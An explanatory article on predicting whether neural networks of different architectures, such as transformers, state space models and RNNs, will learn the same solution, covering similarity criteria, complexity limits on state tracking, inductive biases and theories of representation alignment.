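# Predicting whether different architectures will reach the same solution before training them

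## What it means for two networks to reach the same solution

A neural network is a computer program that learns most of its behaviour from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Two networks with different designs can train on the same task and score equally well, whether they compute their answers in the same way or in different ways. Researchers would like to predict which it will be before training either network, because training is expensive and because much of what people know about networks comes from examining the internals of individual ones. If a second design is likely to reach the same solution as the first, findings about the first, including those about its safety, probably apply to the second. Otherwise, researchers have to redo much of the work.

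Predicting whether two networks will reach "the same solution" requires first defining the term, because it has several reasonable meanings and a pair of networks can satisfy one but not another. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the conflicting conclusions of four recent studies of the same kinds of pretrained models to differences in how strict their tests were.

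### Before and after training

The people who build a network choose its architecture: how many layers it has, how the layers connect, and what operation each performs. A layer is one stage of the computation, which takes a list of numbers from the stage before, combines them, and passes on a new list. The weights are the multipliers in that combination, and a large model has billions of them. The builders also choose an objective, usually a loss, which is a number measuring how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The weights start out random, and training repeatedly changes them by small amounts in the direction that lowers the loss. The starting weights and the order of the examples are chosen randomly, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. Two runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights.

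When a trained network processes an input, each unit in a layer takes a value, called its activation. The pattern of activations across a layer is that layer's representation of the input. The representation can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per unit, so two inputs can lie near each other or far apart. A feature is a direction in that space, or sometimes a single unit, that responds to one recognisable property of the input, such as a curved edge in a photograph. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the causal requirement that turning the feature up or down should change what the network does. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable step or task. The mechanism is the intermediate steps by which the network turns inputs into outputs, and a circuit is a way of describing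 it.

### Origins of the question

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked roughly this question about a single architecture in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers modelled on AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The four networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers then looked for each unit's counterpart in another of the networks by correlating activations over the validation images. Some units had near-perfect counterparts, but for the worst-matched units in the first layer, the best correlation was about 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, and each also had features that no single unit in the comparison network closely matched.

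In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the bolder universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found curve-detecting units in four image architectures, but they called the evidence anecdotal and the claim speculative. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look up each new model in it. If it was mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch.

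Later work split the hypothesis into weak and strong versions. Weak universality, as Barez and colleagues call it, holds that networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, though they may encode them differently. Strong universality adds that their representations approach a common form. Barez and colleagues conclude that recurring features and circuits support the weak version, while the evidence for the strong version consists mostly of similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile.

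### A two-input example

Two networks can produce the same outputs even though their hidden layers represent different information. For example, suppose a network receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and must output x1. Networks A and B both have a hidden layer of two units, followed by a readout that multiplies the first unit by 1 and the second by 0. In A, the first hidden unit copies x1 and the second is always 0. In B, the first copies x1 and the second copies x2.

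Networks A and B both output x1 for every input (x1, x2), so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Their hidden layers differ, however. The inputs (0,0) and (0,5) both produce the activations (0,0) in A, but in B they produce (0,0) and (0,5), which are 5 apart. One can recover x2 from B's hidden layer but not from A's.

| Level of sameness | What one compares | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on test data | Answers to inputs like those in training | Same |
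| Outputs on unfamiliar data | Answers to inputs unlike those in training | Same |
| Representations | How the inputs lie relative to one another in a layer | Different |
| Interchangeable parts | Whether one network's late layers work on the other's early layers | Same: either readout works with either hidden layer |
| Mechanism | The steps that lead from input to output | Same route for x1; B also carries an unused copy of x2 |
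| Location in weight space | The weights, as a point with one coordinate per weight | Different points, with a path of zero loss between them |

As for the last row, A and B differ only in the weight that connects x2 to the second hidden unit, which is 0 in A and 1 in B. The readout doesn't use that unit, so gradually changing the weight from 0 to 1 never changes the output, and the loss stays at zero. Two networks can therefore be in one connected region of perfect solutions and still have different representations.

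Two networks can also do the same computation with different weights. Swapping B's two hidden units, along with the readout weights attached to them, leaves its computation unchanged but moves it to a different point in weight space. Averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks gives a network that outputs (x1 + x2)/2, which is wrong whenever the inputs differ. Li and colleagues had to account for this reordering before they could compare their four networks. Networks with different architectures can't be compared by location in weight space, because their weights have no common coordinates.

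### Which levels imply which

Two networks that give the same output on every possible input also do so on the test data, but networks that match on the test data can still differ on other inputs. Suppose that, in the earlier example, x1 and x2 were equal in all the training and test data. A network that outputs x2 would then get a perfect score, but on the input (0,5) it would give 5 where A gives 0.

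McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that networks with nearly the same score on one test can score very differently on another. They trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the task's development set. They then tested the runs on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, even though all the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting values of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

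*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains that if two networks give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the gap. But two networks with the same outputs may still have quite different representations, as A and B do. A high similarity score between representations is weaker evidence than it looks, because every score leaves out some differences by design (most leave out the order of the units, for instance) and may leave out one that affects the output.

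Whether the networks have interchangeable parts is another separate question. B's readout works on A's hidden layer, which shows that the layer holds what the readout needs, namely x1. The result doesn't depend on what else the layer holds or lacks.

The relation between outputs and mechanism matters most for safety, and the best evidence on it comes from *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They studied ten training runs, differing only in seed, of Pythia-160m, a small open language model with 144 attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is Mary. To find which heads carry the answer, He and colleagues replaced the outputs of a few heads with those from a second sentence that had a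 different answer, and checked whether the model switched to that answer. A set of heads counted as sufficient if the model switched more than 90% of the time.

All ten runs were 91% to 99% accurate, but the accuracy figures don't reveal the following differences between them. Two runs needed only one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the last run, the smallest sufficient set that the search found had five heads. A single head could switch the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run, but the best head in another could do so on only 23.6%.

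In the same paper, He and colleagues prove that two different architectures can behave identically. For networks of binary units, every recurrent network, meaning one that feeds its own state back into itself, has a counterpart without such a loop that gives the same outputs at any chosen delay. No amount of testing inputs and outputs at that delay can tell the two apart, but recording their internal activity can. In the paper's four-unit example, recording a single interior unit was enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

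Whether ten runs with different numbers of heads have different mechanisms depends on how finely one describes a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that a search for circuits can return several that differ in structure but do the same job, so a different circuit need not mean a different mechanism. Some runs may carry out the same steps with more components.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built a test for this coarser kind of sameness that doesn't require writing down the algorithm. They make variants of each model by changing only parts that play no role in its algorithm, then compare each variant's representations with those of the original model and those of the other model. If the two similarities are indistinguishable on average, the models count as sharing an algorithm.

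To calibrate the test, they hand-coded six ways of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. All the models were at least 96% accurate. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, different sorting methods scored 0.43 against one another on average, and sorting methods scored 0.01 against counting methods. Mechanisms therefore seem to be similar by degree, and a yes-or-no verdict requires choosing a cut-off.

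An exact match in weight space is the strictest level, because two networks with the same architecture and weights are identical in every other respect. Looser matches in weight space can still be informative. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 BERT runs by whether a path of low loss joined their weights. The groups essentially matched the split between runs that did well on the unfamiliar sentences and runs that failed on them.

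### The forecast as a probability

Because training is partly random, a forecast about two networks that do not exist yet has to be a probability. Shi and colleagues give it an exact form. A learning condition, r, lists five things: the distribution that the data come from, the number of training samples, the model class (for a neural network, its architecture), the objective, and the training procedure. Each run under r draws its own sample and its own random choices. A criterion of sameness, Q, is a stated test with a tolerance, which a pair of trained networks passes or fails. The forecast for conditions r_A and r_B is then

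p_Q(r_A, r_B) = the probability that A and B pass Q,

where A comes from a run under r_A and B from an independent run under r_B. Shi and colleagues use criteria that compare representations, but Q could as well be a test on outputs or on circuits.

The probability that two networks reach the same solution depends on the criterion Q used to compare them. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair that passes the first also passes the second, so switching to a stronger criterion cannot raise the probability. Requiring all the distances between inputs to match, up to an overall scale, is stronger than requiring each input to keep the same nearest neighbours. If someone predicts an 80% chance of "the same solution" without specifying Q and its tolerance, no measurement can contradict the prediction.

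Checking a forecast takes many runs. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues call agreement reliable only if they can be 95% confident that more than 90% of pairs pass. By the standard formula, this requires at least 29 pairs that share no runs, even if every pair passes. Ten runs of one model is a lot for a language model, but it gives only five such pairs. If all five passed, we could conclude with the same confidence only that the true pass rate is above about 55%.

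Any comparison between architectures also needs a baseline for how often two runs of one architecture pass the criterion when only the seed differs. Without it, a failure to match is weak evidence that architecture matters. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that learn to reproduce their input through a hidden layer. They also drew a new training sample for each run. Under plain gradient descent, 0 of 48 pairs agreed on the distances between inputs at every finite sample size they tried. When they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably at 4,096 samples or more. Someone who compared two different architectures under plain gradient descent and found no agreement might well wrongly blame the architectures.

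The ten Pythia runs give a baseline for a circuit criterion under which two runs match if they need the same number of heads. On the sizes that He and colleagues found, 10 of the 45 pairs match, or 22%. A hypothetical second transformer design that settled on two heads every time would match four Pythia runs in ten, which is more often than two Pythia runs match each other. Each architecture therefore needs its own baseline. When a criterion sorts networks into classes, as this one does, the chance of a match between two architectures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their baselines (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Here that ceiling is the square root of 0.22 × 1, or about 47%. For criteria with a tolerance, the ceiling is only a rule of thumb, since A can be close to B, and B to C, without A being close to C.

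Comparing outputs requires a baseline, just as comparing circuits does. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of Pythia models trained from different seeds, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs drift apart early in training, and the larger models then slowly come back together. The smallest models finish about as far apart as they were before training, and on rare words the runs end up further apart than they began. The measure requires both models to divide text into the same units, so it often can't be used to compare models from different developers.

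## Forecasting from the architecture: what each design can compute and tends to learn

We can sometimes rule out a shared solution from the architectures of two networks alone. If one architecture cannot carry out a procedure on inputs of the required length, training cannot make it use that procedure, so the two networks cannot both solve the task that way. More often, both architectures can carry out the procedure, and the forecast depends on their inductive biases, meaning which solutions each tends to learn among those that fit the data equally well.

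Much of the research on both questions compares transformers, the design behind most language models, with state space models (SSMs), a family that includes Mamba. The two store information from earlier inputs very differently, so they are a natural pair to check for different solutions.

### How the two designs store the past

A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) in its context window, so its memory grows with the text. At each new position, an attention layer computes a query from the current token and compares it with a key computed from each stored token. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the stored records.

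An SSM keeps only a list of numbers of fixed size, its state h, and updates it at every token x:

h_i = A_i h_{i−1} + B_i x_i

The matrix A_i determines what the layer keeps of the old state, and B_i determines what it adds. In S4, an early SSM, A_i is the same at every step. In Mamba, A_i changes with the input but is diagonal, so it rescales each number in the state separately. Older recurrent neural networks (RNNs) also pass the state through a nonlinear function at every step. SSMs leave that function out of the update, so the recurrence unrolls into a sum that hardware can compute for all positions at once. This makes SSMs easier to train at scale than RNNs but also limits what they can compute.

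### Following five objects through a series of swaps

State tracking means working out the current state of something from a series of changes to it. Suppose objects A, B, C, D and E occupy positions 1 to 5, and a text gives instructions to swap the objects in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. The order goes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so an RNN can hold the current order in its state and look up the next one after each swap. A single layer can therefore follow a series of any length.

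A transformer has no such running state. It processes all the positions in parallel, one layer after another. If each layer applied one more swap, a 12-layer model could follow only 12. It can follow many more by merging neighbouring swaps. The first layer combines them into pairs, the second combines the pairs into fours, and so on, until one combined rearrangement covers the whole series. A hundred swaps take seven layers, and 12 layers are enough for 4,096. A 12-layer transformer and a one-layer RNN can therefore both give the right answer for a hundred swaps, but the transformer can't apply them one at a time as the RNN can. The two would count as the same solution under a criterion based on outputs, but not under one based on mechanism.

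Some tracking problems have a shortcut that works for inputs of any length with a fixed number of layers. If a light starts off, you can tell whether it is on now by counting the times someone flipped the switch and checking whether the count is odd. Two such counts are enough to track three objects. Five is the smallest number of objects whose rearrangements can't be broken down into such counts.

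Complexity theory makes this precise with two classes of problems. TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, a size that grows at most polynomially with the input, and gates that can check whether at least k of their inputs are on. In NC1, the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Following five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC1, and earlier work showed that everything a transformer computes in a single pass is in TC0. If the two classes differ, any transformer of fixed depth will fail at the task once the series is long enough.

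The SSMs S4 and Mamba share this limit with transformers, even though they update a state as RNNs do. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves this by unrolling the recurrence, so that each past input appears multiplied by all the A matrices applied since. In S4 that product is a power of one fixed matrix, and in Mamba it reduces to ordinary multiplication of numbers because the matrices are diagonal. TC0 circuits can compute both. Because RNNs escape the limit, the result can rule out a shared solution between Mamba and an RNN, but it gives no reason to expect Mamba to differ from a transformer.

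Merrill and colleagues also trained models on an equally hard version of the task in theory, using the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. One-layer RNNs learned it at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, and the transformers needed at least as many as the other two. These three designs also needed more layers for longer sequences on another 60-state task, although a fixed-depth circuit exists for it and the theory does not rule out their solving it with a fixed number of layers. The experiment doesn't show whether they cannot express that circuit or training fails to find it.

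### Is the conjecture still open?

The limit depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. Most complexity theorists believe it, but a proof still looked distant in June, when *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) called the necessary lower bounds "a central open problem". Researchers lacked strong bounds even for three-layer threshold circuits.

AI systems have settled many famous problems since then, but the conjecture is probably still open. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts, which resolve 372 open problems, and does not include the conjecture among the highlights. The conjecture is also missing from the November results in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), which include VP ≠ VNP, a separation between two classes of algebraic computation. Neither blog post is a complete list,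 so I would not treat the conjecture's status as certain.

A proof that the two classes differ would make the exclusion unconditional. If they are equal, a fixed-depth circuit for following five objects exists, but a transformer still might not be able to express it.

The limit also applies only to what a model computes in one pass. A transformer that writes down the new order after every swap only has to apply one swap to the latest order, so it can keep going for as long as it can keep writing. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that written reasoning stays within TC0 if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because there are few enough possible texts of that length for one circuit to check them all at once. This argument doesn't settle what longer reasoning can do.

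### What later recurrent designs changed

Recurrent models can overcome the limit with a different update rule. Merrill and colleagues tried a small change, letting the input determine a full matrix A instead of a diagonal one. A single layer of this variant, IDS4, learned the five-object task, as an RNN did.

Another option is the delta rule, one of the SSM updates analysed in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026). It sets A = I − βkkᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves the state unchanged, k is a direction computed from the input, and β is the strength of the update. With β = 2 and k = (1, 0, −1, 0, 0)/√2, this matrix exactly swaps the first and third numbers of a five-number state. If the design keeps k at length one and β below 1, the update can only shrink the state along k, so the layer can't perform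 the swap or follow the objects in this direct way.

*M²RNN* (2026) returns to a nonlinear update, with a matrix as the state, and cites the five-object problem as a reason for more expressive models. But nonlinear updates are harder to compute in parallel, as Merrill and colleagues had pointed out.

S4 and Mamba also differ in what they can compute. In *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) prove that no Mamba-type SSM with fixed numerical precision can tell, for every length, whether a string of identical letters has an even length. Each repetition of the letter multiplies a number in the state by the same non-negative factor and adds the same amount. The number therefore moves in one direction until it settles or reaches the limit of the precision, after which the output stops changing. An S4-type model can solve the problem by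 using its state matrix A to swap two numbers at every step.

The proof requires non-negative factors, because a factor of −1 would flip a number's sign with every letter and so track whether the letter count is odd or even. Mamba-type models can, however, check whether one condition has held continuously since some event, which Alsmann and colleagues conjecture that S4-type models cannot do. The label "SSM" is too broad for this kind of forecast, because the answer depends on the form of A.

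### Where memory separates attention from SSMs

Mamba and transformers are similar at state tracking but differ at retrieval. Arda and colleagues analyse a task in which every item arrives with one of R labels, and the model has to retrieve the latest item with a given label. Attention can compare labels when the request arrives, and the width it needs grows only with the logarithm of R. A state-space model (SSM) such as Mamba has to keep the items separate in its state before the request arrives, and the paper proves that its width must grow almost in proportion to R.

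The proof covers simplified SSMs whose input-dependent updates occur only in the first layer, but it requires no unproven conjecture. Tests on two-layer models agreed with it. As R rose from 8 to 128, the transformer needed a total width between 10 and 24 to reach a score of 0.8, where 1 is the best possible. Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, needed a rapidly increasing width to reach the same score.

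The SSM has the advantage when the relevant item is always a fixed number of steps back, because it can retrieve the item with a short fixed filter and compress everything else. In a test with a delay of 16 steps, the lowest-memory transformer to reach 0.8 used 5.2 times as much memory as the lowest-memory Mamba-2 model to do so.

### Which functions an architecture favours

If both designs can express several solutions that fit the data, one way to forecast which they will learn is to draw weights at random, without training, and see which functions come up most often. Suppose a single unit receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero, with w1, w2 and b drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. On average, 13 draws out of 48 produce a unit that outputs 0 for every input, and one in 48 produces AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. No choice of w1, w2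 and b makes the unit compute "exactly one input is 1".

Suppose the training data give the answer 0 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) but leave out (1,1). Only "always 0" and AND fit. If training produces these two functions in the same proportion as random weights do, a unit with b will output 0 on the missing input in 13 of 14 runs. A unit without b cannot compute AND, so it will output 0 every time. The two designs should therefore agree on the missing input in 13 of 14 runs.

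Real networks can compute far too many functions for such a count. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) instead measured the complexity of the functions that networks compute with random weights. They evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs and scored its output using measures such as how rapidly it varied across the grid and how well it compressed.

Networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, produced simple functions almost every time, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard range, also favoured simple functions. With activation functions such as sine or tanh, large weights and extra layers made the functions much more complex. Multiplying activations together, as attention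 does, had a similar effect even with ReLU. The width of the network did not affect how complex the functions were.

These results help forecast what trained networks do only if training behaves like the random draw. Teney and colleagues cite Chiang and others, who found that random weights that happen to fit the training data also do well on test data, without any gradient descent. Teney and colleagues reproduced this with a different loss but not with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions, which suggests that the good test performance came from the architecture's preference for them.

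They also trained networks on data with two possible solutions. Each image showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and either one was enough to predict the label. Networks that tended to compute simple functions before training relied on the colour. Multiplying the input to each activation function by a constant made the untrained networks' functions more complex. After training, these networks had learned the digit better, but beyond a certain point their accuracy on it fell again.

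Another task, which had three versions, was to classify sums of integers by their remainder after division. ReLU networks could fit all the training data, but they did well on new examples only in the version where the answer changed most slowly with the sum. Some networks biased toward complex functions learned all three versions, but not every activation function worked, even after tuning. A complexity score therefore narrows down the kind of function a network will learn but doesn't identify the exact function.

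Most of these experiments used small networks, but untrained GPT-2 transformers also generated fairly simple token sequences, and changing the activation function changed how complex the sequences were. None of the experiments tested SSMs.

### Equal or fading weight on the past

Arda and colleagues do make that comparison, and they predict a specific difference. In their task, a model receives pairs of numbers x and y, where y is θ times x plus noise, and has to predict y for the next x. The multiplier θ is hidden and changes from one sequence to the next, so the model must estimate it from the earlier pairs in the sequence. The weights it gives to past pairs make up its kernel.

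They derive the best kernel each design can achieve in a very simple version, with one layer, no softmax in the attention and a fixed A in the SSM. Attention's kernel is flat, with equal weight on every pair in a window of L steps. The SSM's kernel fades, because each step multiplies the weight of older pairs by a factor α. If x, θ and the noise all have variance 1 and the sequence has 100 steps, their formulas give L = 30 and α of about 0.94. A pair from 30 steps ago then still has about 18% of the newest pair's weight in the SSM, but has just dropped out of attention's window.

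Normalisation and extra layers let practical models of both designs go beyond these kernels, but the forecast is that each will still tend towards the kernel of its simple version. The researchers tested this with a one-layer transformer modelled on Meta's open LLaMA language models and a one-layer Mamba-2, using one task where equal weights are optimal and another where fading weights are.

Over 20 seeds, the transformer learned flatter kernels and Mamba-2 learned fading ones, whichever task they trained on. On the equal-weight task, Mamba-2's regret (its accumulated error beyond the best possible predictor's) was 1.9 times the transformer's. On the fading-weight task, the transformer's regret was 4.3 times Mamba-2's.

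These gaps could arise because each model cannot represent the other's kernel, or because it learns its own more readily. To find out which, the researchers started each model from weights that leaned towards the other's kernel, without changing either architecture. This closed most of both gaps, so each model could represent both kernels closely but learned one more readily. The forecast therefore depends on standard starting weights. Starting weights mattered less in Teney and colleagues' setting. When they started training an architecture that favoured simple functions from a complex solution, it still did not end with a complex one. Changing the starting weights seems to change what an architecture tends to learn in some tasks but not in others.

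### One architecture, two mechanisms

Sometimes an architecture does not clearly favor one solution. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia and GPT-2 models, which are both transformers, to follow sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. They considered several procedures from theory, including going one step at a time, pairwise merging and, for three objects, the fixed-depth counting shortcut. They found no evidence of the step-by-step procedure or the counting shortcut. The models learned either pairwise merging or a variant that the researchers had not seen anyone propose. The variant first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then finds the answer among the rest by merging.

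To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations for the first few positions at one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. In models that merge, the stretch they had to restore roughly doubled with each layer. In models that had learned the variant, restoring too short a stretch at the middle layers produced orders with the wrong parity (odd instead of even, or the reverse). A simple classifier could also read the parity from the middle layers of these models, but only from the last layer of the merging models, if at all. The two procedures would produce these signs, but the signs don't prove that the models follow them exactly.

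Models with the same architecture and starting weights could learn either mechanism, depending only on the order of the training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn merging if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the variant if they had not. Model size made little difference. The mechanism matters in practice because models that learned merging generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

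If GPT-2 runs split exactly evenly between two mechanisms, two of them will match half the time. A GPT-2 run will also match a run of any other architecture half the time, as long as the other run also learns one of the two. This is true whichever mechanism the other architecture prefers, so learning more about its design can't improve the forecast.

Taking earlier training into account can improve the forecast. When Li, Guo and Andreas first trained models to predict only whether the number of swaps was odd or even, the models went on to learn the variant. Even pretrained Pythia models did so, though they otherwise tended to learn merging. New models first trained on artificial documents with a topic structure always learned merging, whereas first training on random sequences did not change the odds. The researchers could also identify a run's mechanism from its errors after 10,000 training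 steps, so a short trial run may substitute for a forecast.

### How much to trust each forecast

The most reliable of these forecasts are proofs that an architecture cannot compute a particular solution, provided that the real model meets the proof's assumptions. I rank the results on looking up labelled items and on even-length strings first, because they need no conjecture. The five-object limit comes just behind them, since it depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. These results can only rule out a shared solution, because a model may not learn a solution that it can express. For example, transformers can in theory express the counting shortcut for three objects, but none of the models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained appeared to learn it.

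Among forecasts of what an architecture tends to learn, the one about flat and fading kernels is the strongest. It follows from a derivation, predicts a specific difference, and held across 20 seeds, although only in one-layer models on simple tasks. The complexity of random networks applies to a wider range of designs but predicts only the general character of what they learn. Forecasts of which of two workable mechanisms a single run will learn are the least reliable. The architecture gives at best the odds, which are about even for GPT-2 on this task, and a better forecast requires knowing the training data.

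## Forecasting from the data and the training objective

Two architectures that can each express several solutions will still reach the same one if the data and the objective rule out all the others. This rarely happens, but in the simplest networks, researchers can write down every solution and work out exactly how far the data narrow them down.

### How much a task leaves open

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse a two-layer network with no activation functions. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W1 to give the hidden representation, and the readout multiplies that by W2. The loss depends only on the product W2W1. If we stretch or rotate the hidden layer with an invertible matrix Q and undo the change in the readout, the output stays the same, because (W2Q⁻¹)(QW1) = W2W1. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task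 doesn't need, as long as the readout ignores it or cancels it out.

Networks A and B from the earlier example, which receive x1 and x2 and must output x1, are both solutions of this kind. A third solution, C, has hidden units that hold x1 + 3x2 and x2, and its readout subtracts three times the second from the first. The table shows how the three networks represent the inputs (1,0) and (0,5). The similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their activations.

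| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | x1 and 0 | x1 and x2 | x1 + 3x2 and x2 |
| Readout weights | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and −3 |
| Similarity of (1,0) to itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Similarity of (1,0) to (0,5) | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Similarity of (0,5) to itself | 0 | 25 | 250 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 3 | 21 |

All three networks are right on every input, but (0,5) produces no activity in A, while in C its activity points in almost the same direction as that of (1,0), with a cosine of 0.95. Larger networks have far more freedom in how they represent inputs. For a task about categories of things, Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points.

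### Small weights and weight noise

A preference for small weights removes most of this freedom. Among all the solutions, Braun and colleagues pick out those with the smallest sum of squared weights and prove that they all have the same matrix of similarities between training inputs:

XᵀVSVᵀX

Each column of X is one training input. V and S come from the best linear map from inputs to targets. V holds the input directions that affect the target, and S holds the strength of each effect. In the example, the best map copies x1, so V is the x1 direction and S is 1. The similarity of two inputs is then the product of their x1 values. This gives 1 for (1,0) with itself, 0 for (1,0) with (0,5), and 0 for (0,5) with itself, which are A's values in the table. A and its rotated copies are the solutions with the smallest weights.

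The number of hidden units does not appear in the formula, so a network with 2 hidden units and one with 200 will represent the training inputs identically, up to a rotation, if both have the smallest possible weights. In this case, the data and the objective determine the representation.

Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise can explain why a network would end up with such a solution, because both depend only on the product W2W1, which is the same for A, B and C.

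Noise in the weights has a different effect. Suppose the readout weight on the second unit drifts from 0 to 0.1. On the input (0,5), A still outputs 0 because its second unit's activation is 0, but B outputs 0.5. In general, the hidden activations multiply noise in the readout weights, and the readout weights multiply noise in the first layer, so the solutions most robust to weight noise keep both small. Braun and colleagues prove that the training data also determine the similarity matrix of these solutions. It generally differs from the matrix for the smallest-weight solutions, but the two are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

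Braun and colleagues then tested whether networks with ReLU activations behave similarly. They trained one with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and rearranged its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also altered trained networks by rescaling units, adding useless ones or duplicating existing ones, while keeping the output exactly the same. The altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to the weights, though duplication did less harm because the copies average out some of the noise.

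The theory describes the available solutions but not how training selects one. To forecast a representation, we also need to know whether training favours small weights, robustness or something else.

### Alignment from noisy gradients

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a network, estimates each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples, which makes the changes noisy. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves that this noise can be enough to align two different networks. The hypothesis is that capable models converge on a common representation even if they train on different data.

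Each network is a stack of trainable linear layers between two fixed matrices, which stand in for the rest of the architecture. The stacks can differ in width and depth, and one network's inputs can be a linear transformation of the other's. The proof shows that every hidden layer of one network still matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and a change of scale. This is surprising because most perfect solutions are not aligned, as B and C show.

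The mechanism works as follows. The targets contain random noise, so individual examples keep pulling on the weights even after the network has found the best map. The strength of the pull depends on how the network divides the map among its layers. With a finite learning rate η, SGD approximately minimises

average loss + η × average squared gradient,

where the gradient measures the pull of a single example. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, the second term favours those with the weakest pull, and Ziyin and Chuang show that rotation and scale are the only freedom left in their hidden layers.

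Suppose two networks, each with one hidden layer, must output x1 and x2, which are independent and have equal variance, and the targets have equal noise. The first network receives (x1, x2) and the second receives (x1, 4x2). If a hidden unit holds r times a feature, its readout weight must be 1/r, so the error signal returning to the unit is also proportional to 1/r. The pull is weakest when activations and error signals have the same pattern across the units. That requires the ratio of r to 1/r to be the same for both features, so r must be equal for both. The factor of 4 therefore doesn't affect the hidden representation, which is the same in both networks up to scale and rotation.

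Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the alignment:

- Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, favours a different solution.
- Training with infinitely small steps and no batch noise, an idealisation called gradient flow, removes the term that aligns the networks, so the starting weights leave a permanent trace.
- Transforming the targets, unlike transforming the inputs, changes the representation. Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody has confirmed this prediction experimentally.
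- One network may get stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes before the loss is at its lowest.
- Each network's data may contain features that the other's lack.
- The aligned solution may be so sensitive to small changes in the weights that SGD can't settle there at the chosen learning rate.

The proof also requires the remaining errors to be independent of the input, which is unlikely on real tasks, where some inputs are harder than others.

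Weight decay has opposite effects in the two theories because one compares networks trained on identical data, while the other allows their inputs to be scaled differently. On identical data, weight decay leads linear networks with one hidden layer to the same similarity matrix, whatever their width. But the matrix depends on how the inputs are scaled. In the example, the second network receives 4x2 and must scale it by 1/4. Weight decay splits this factor evenly between the layers, so each scales by 1/2 and the hidden layer holds x1 and 2x2, while the first network's holds x1 and x2.

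Under weight decay, the solution also depends on depth. If the task is to multiply x1 by 16 and leave x2 unchanged, a network with one hidden layer has amplified x1 four times by that layer. A network with two hidden layers has amplified x1 about 2.5 times by the first and 6.3 times by the second, so neither matches the hidden layer of the shallower network.

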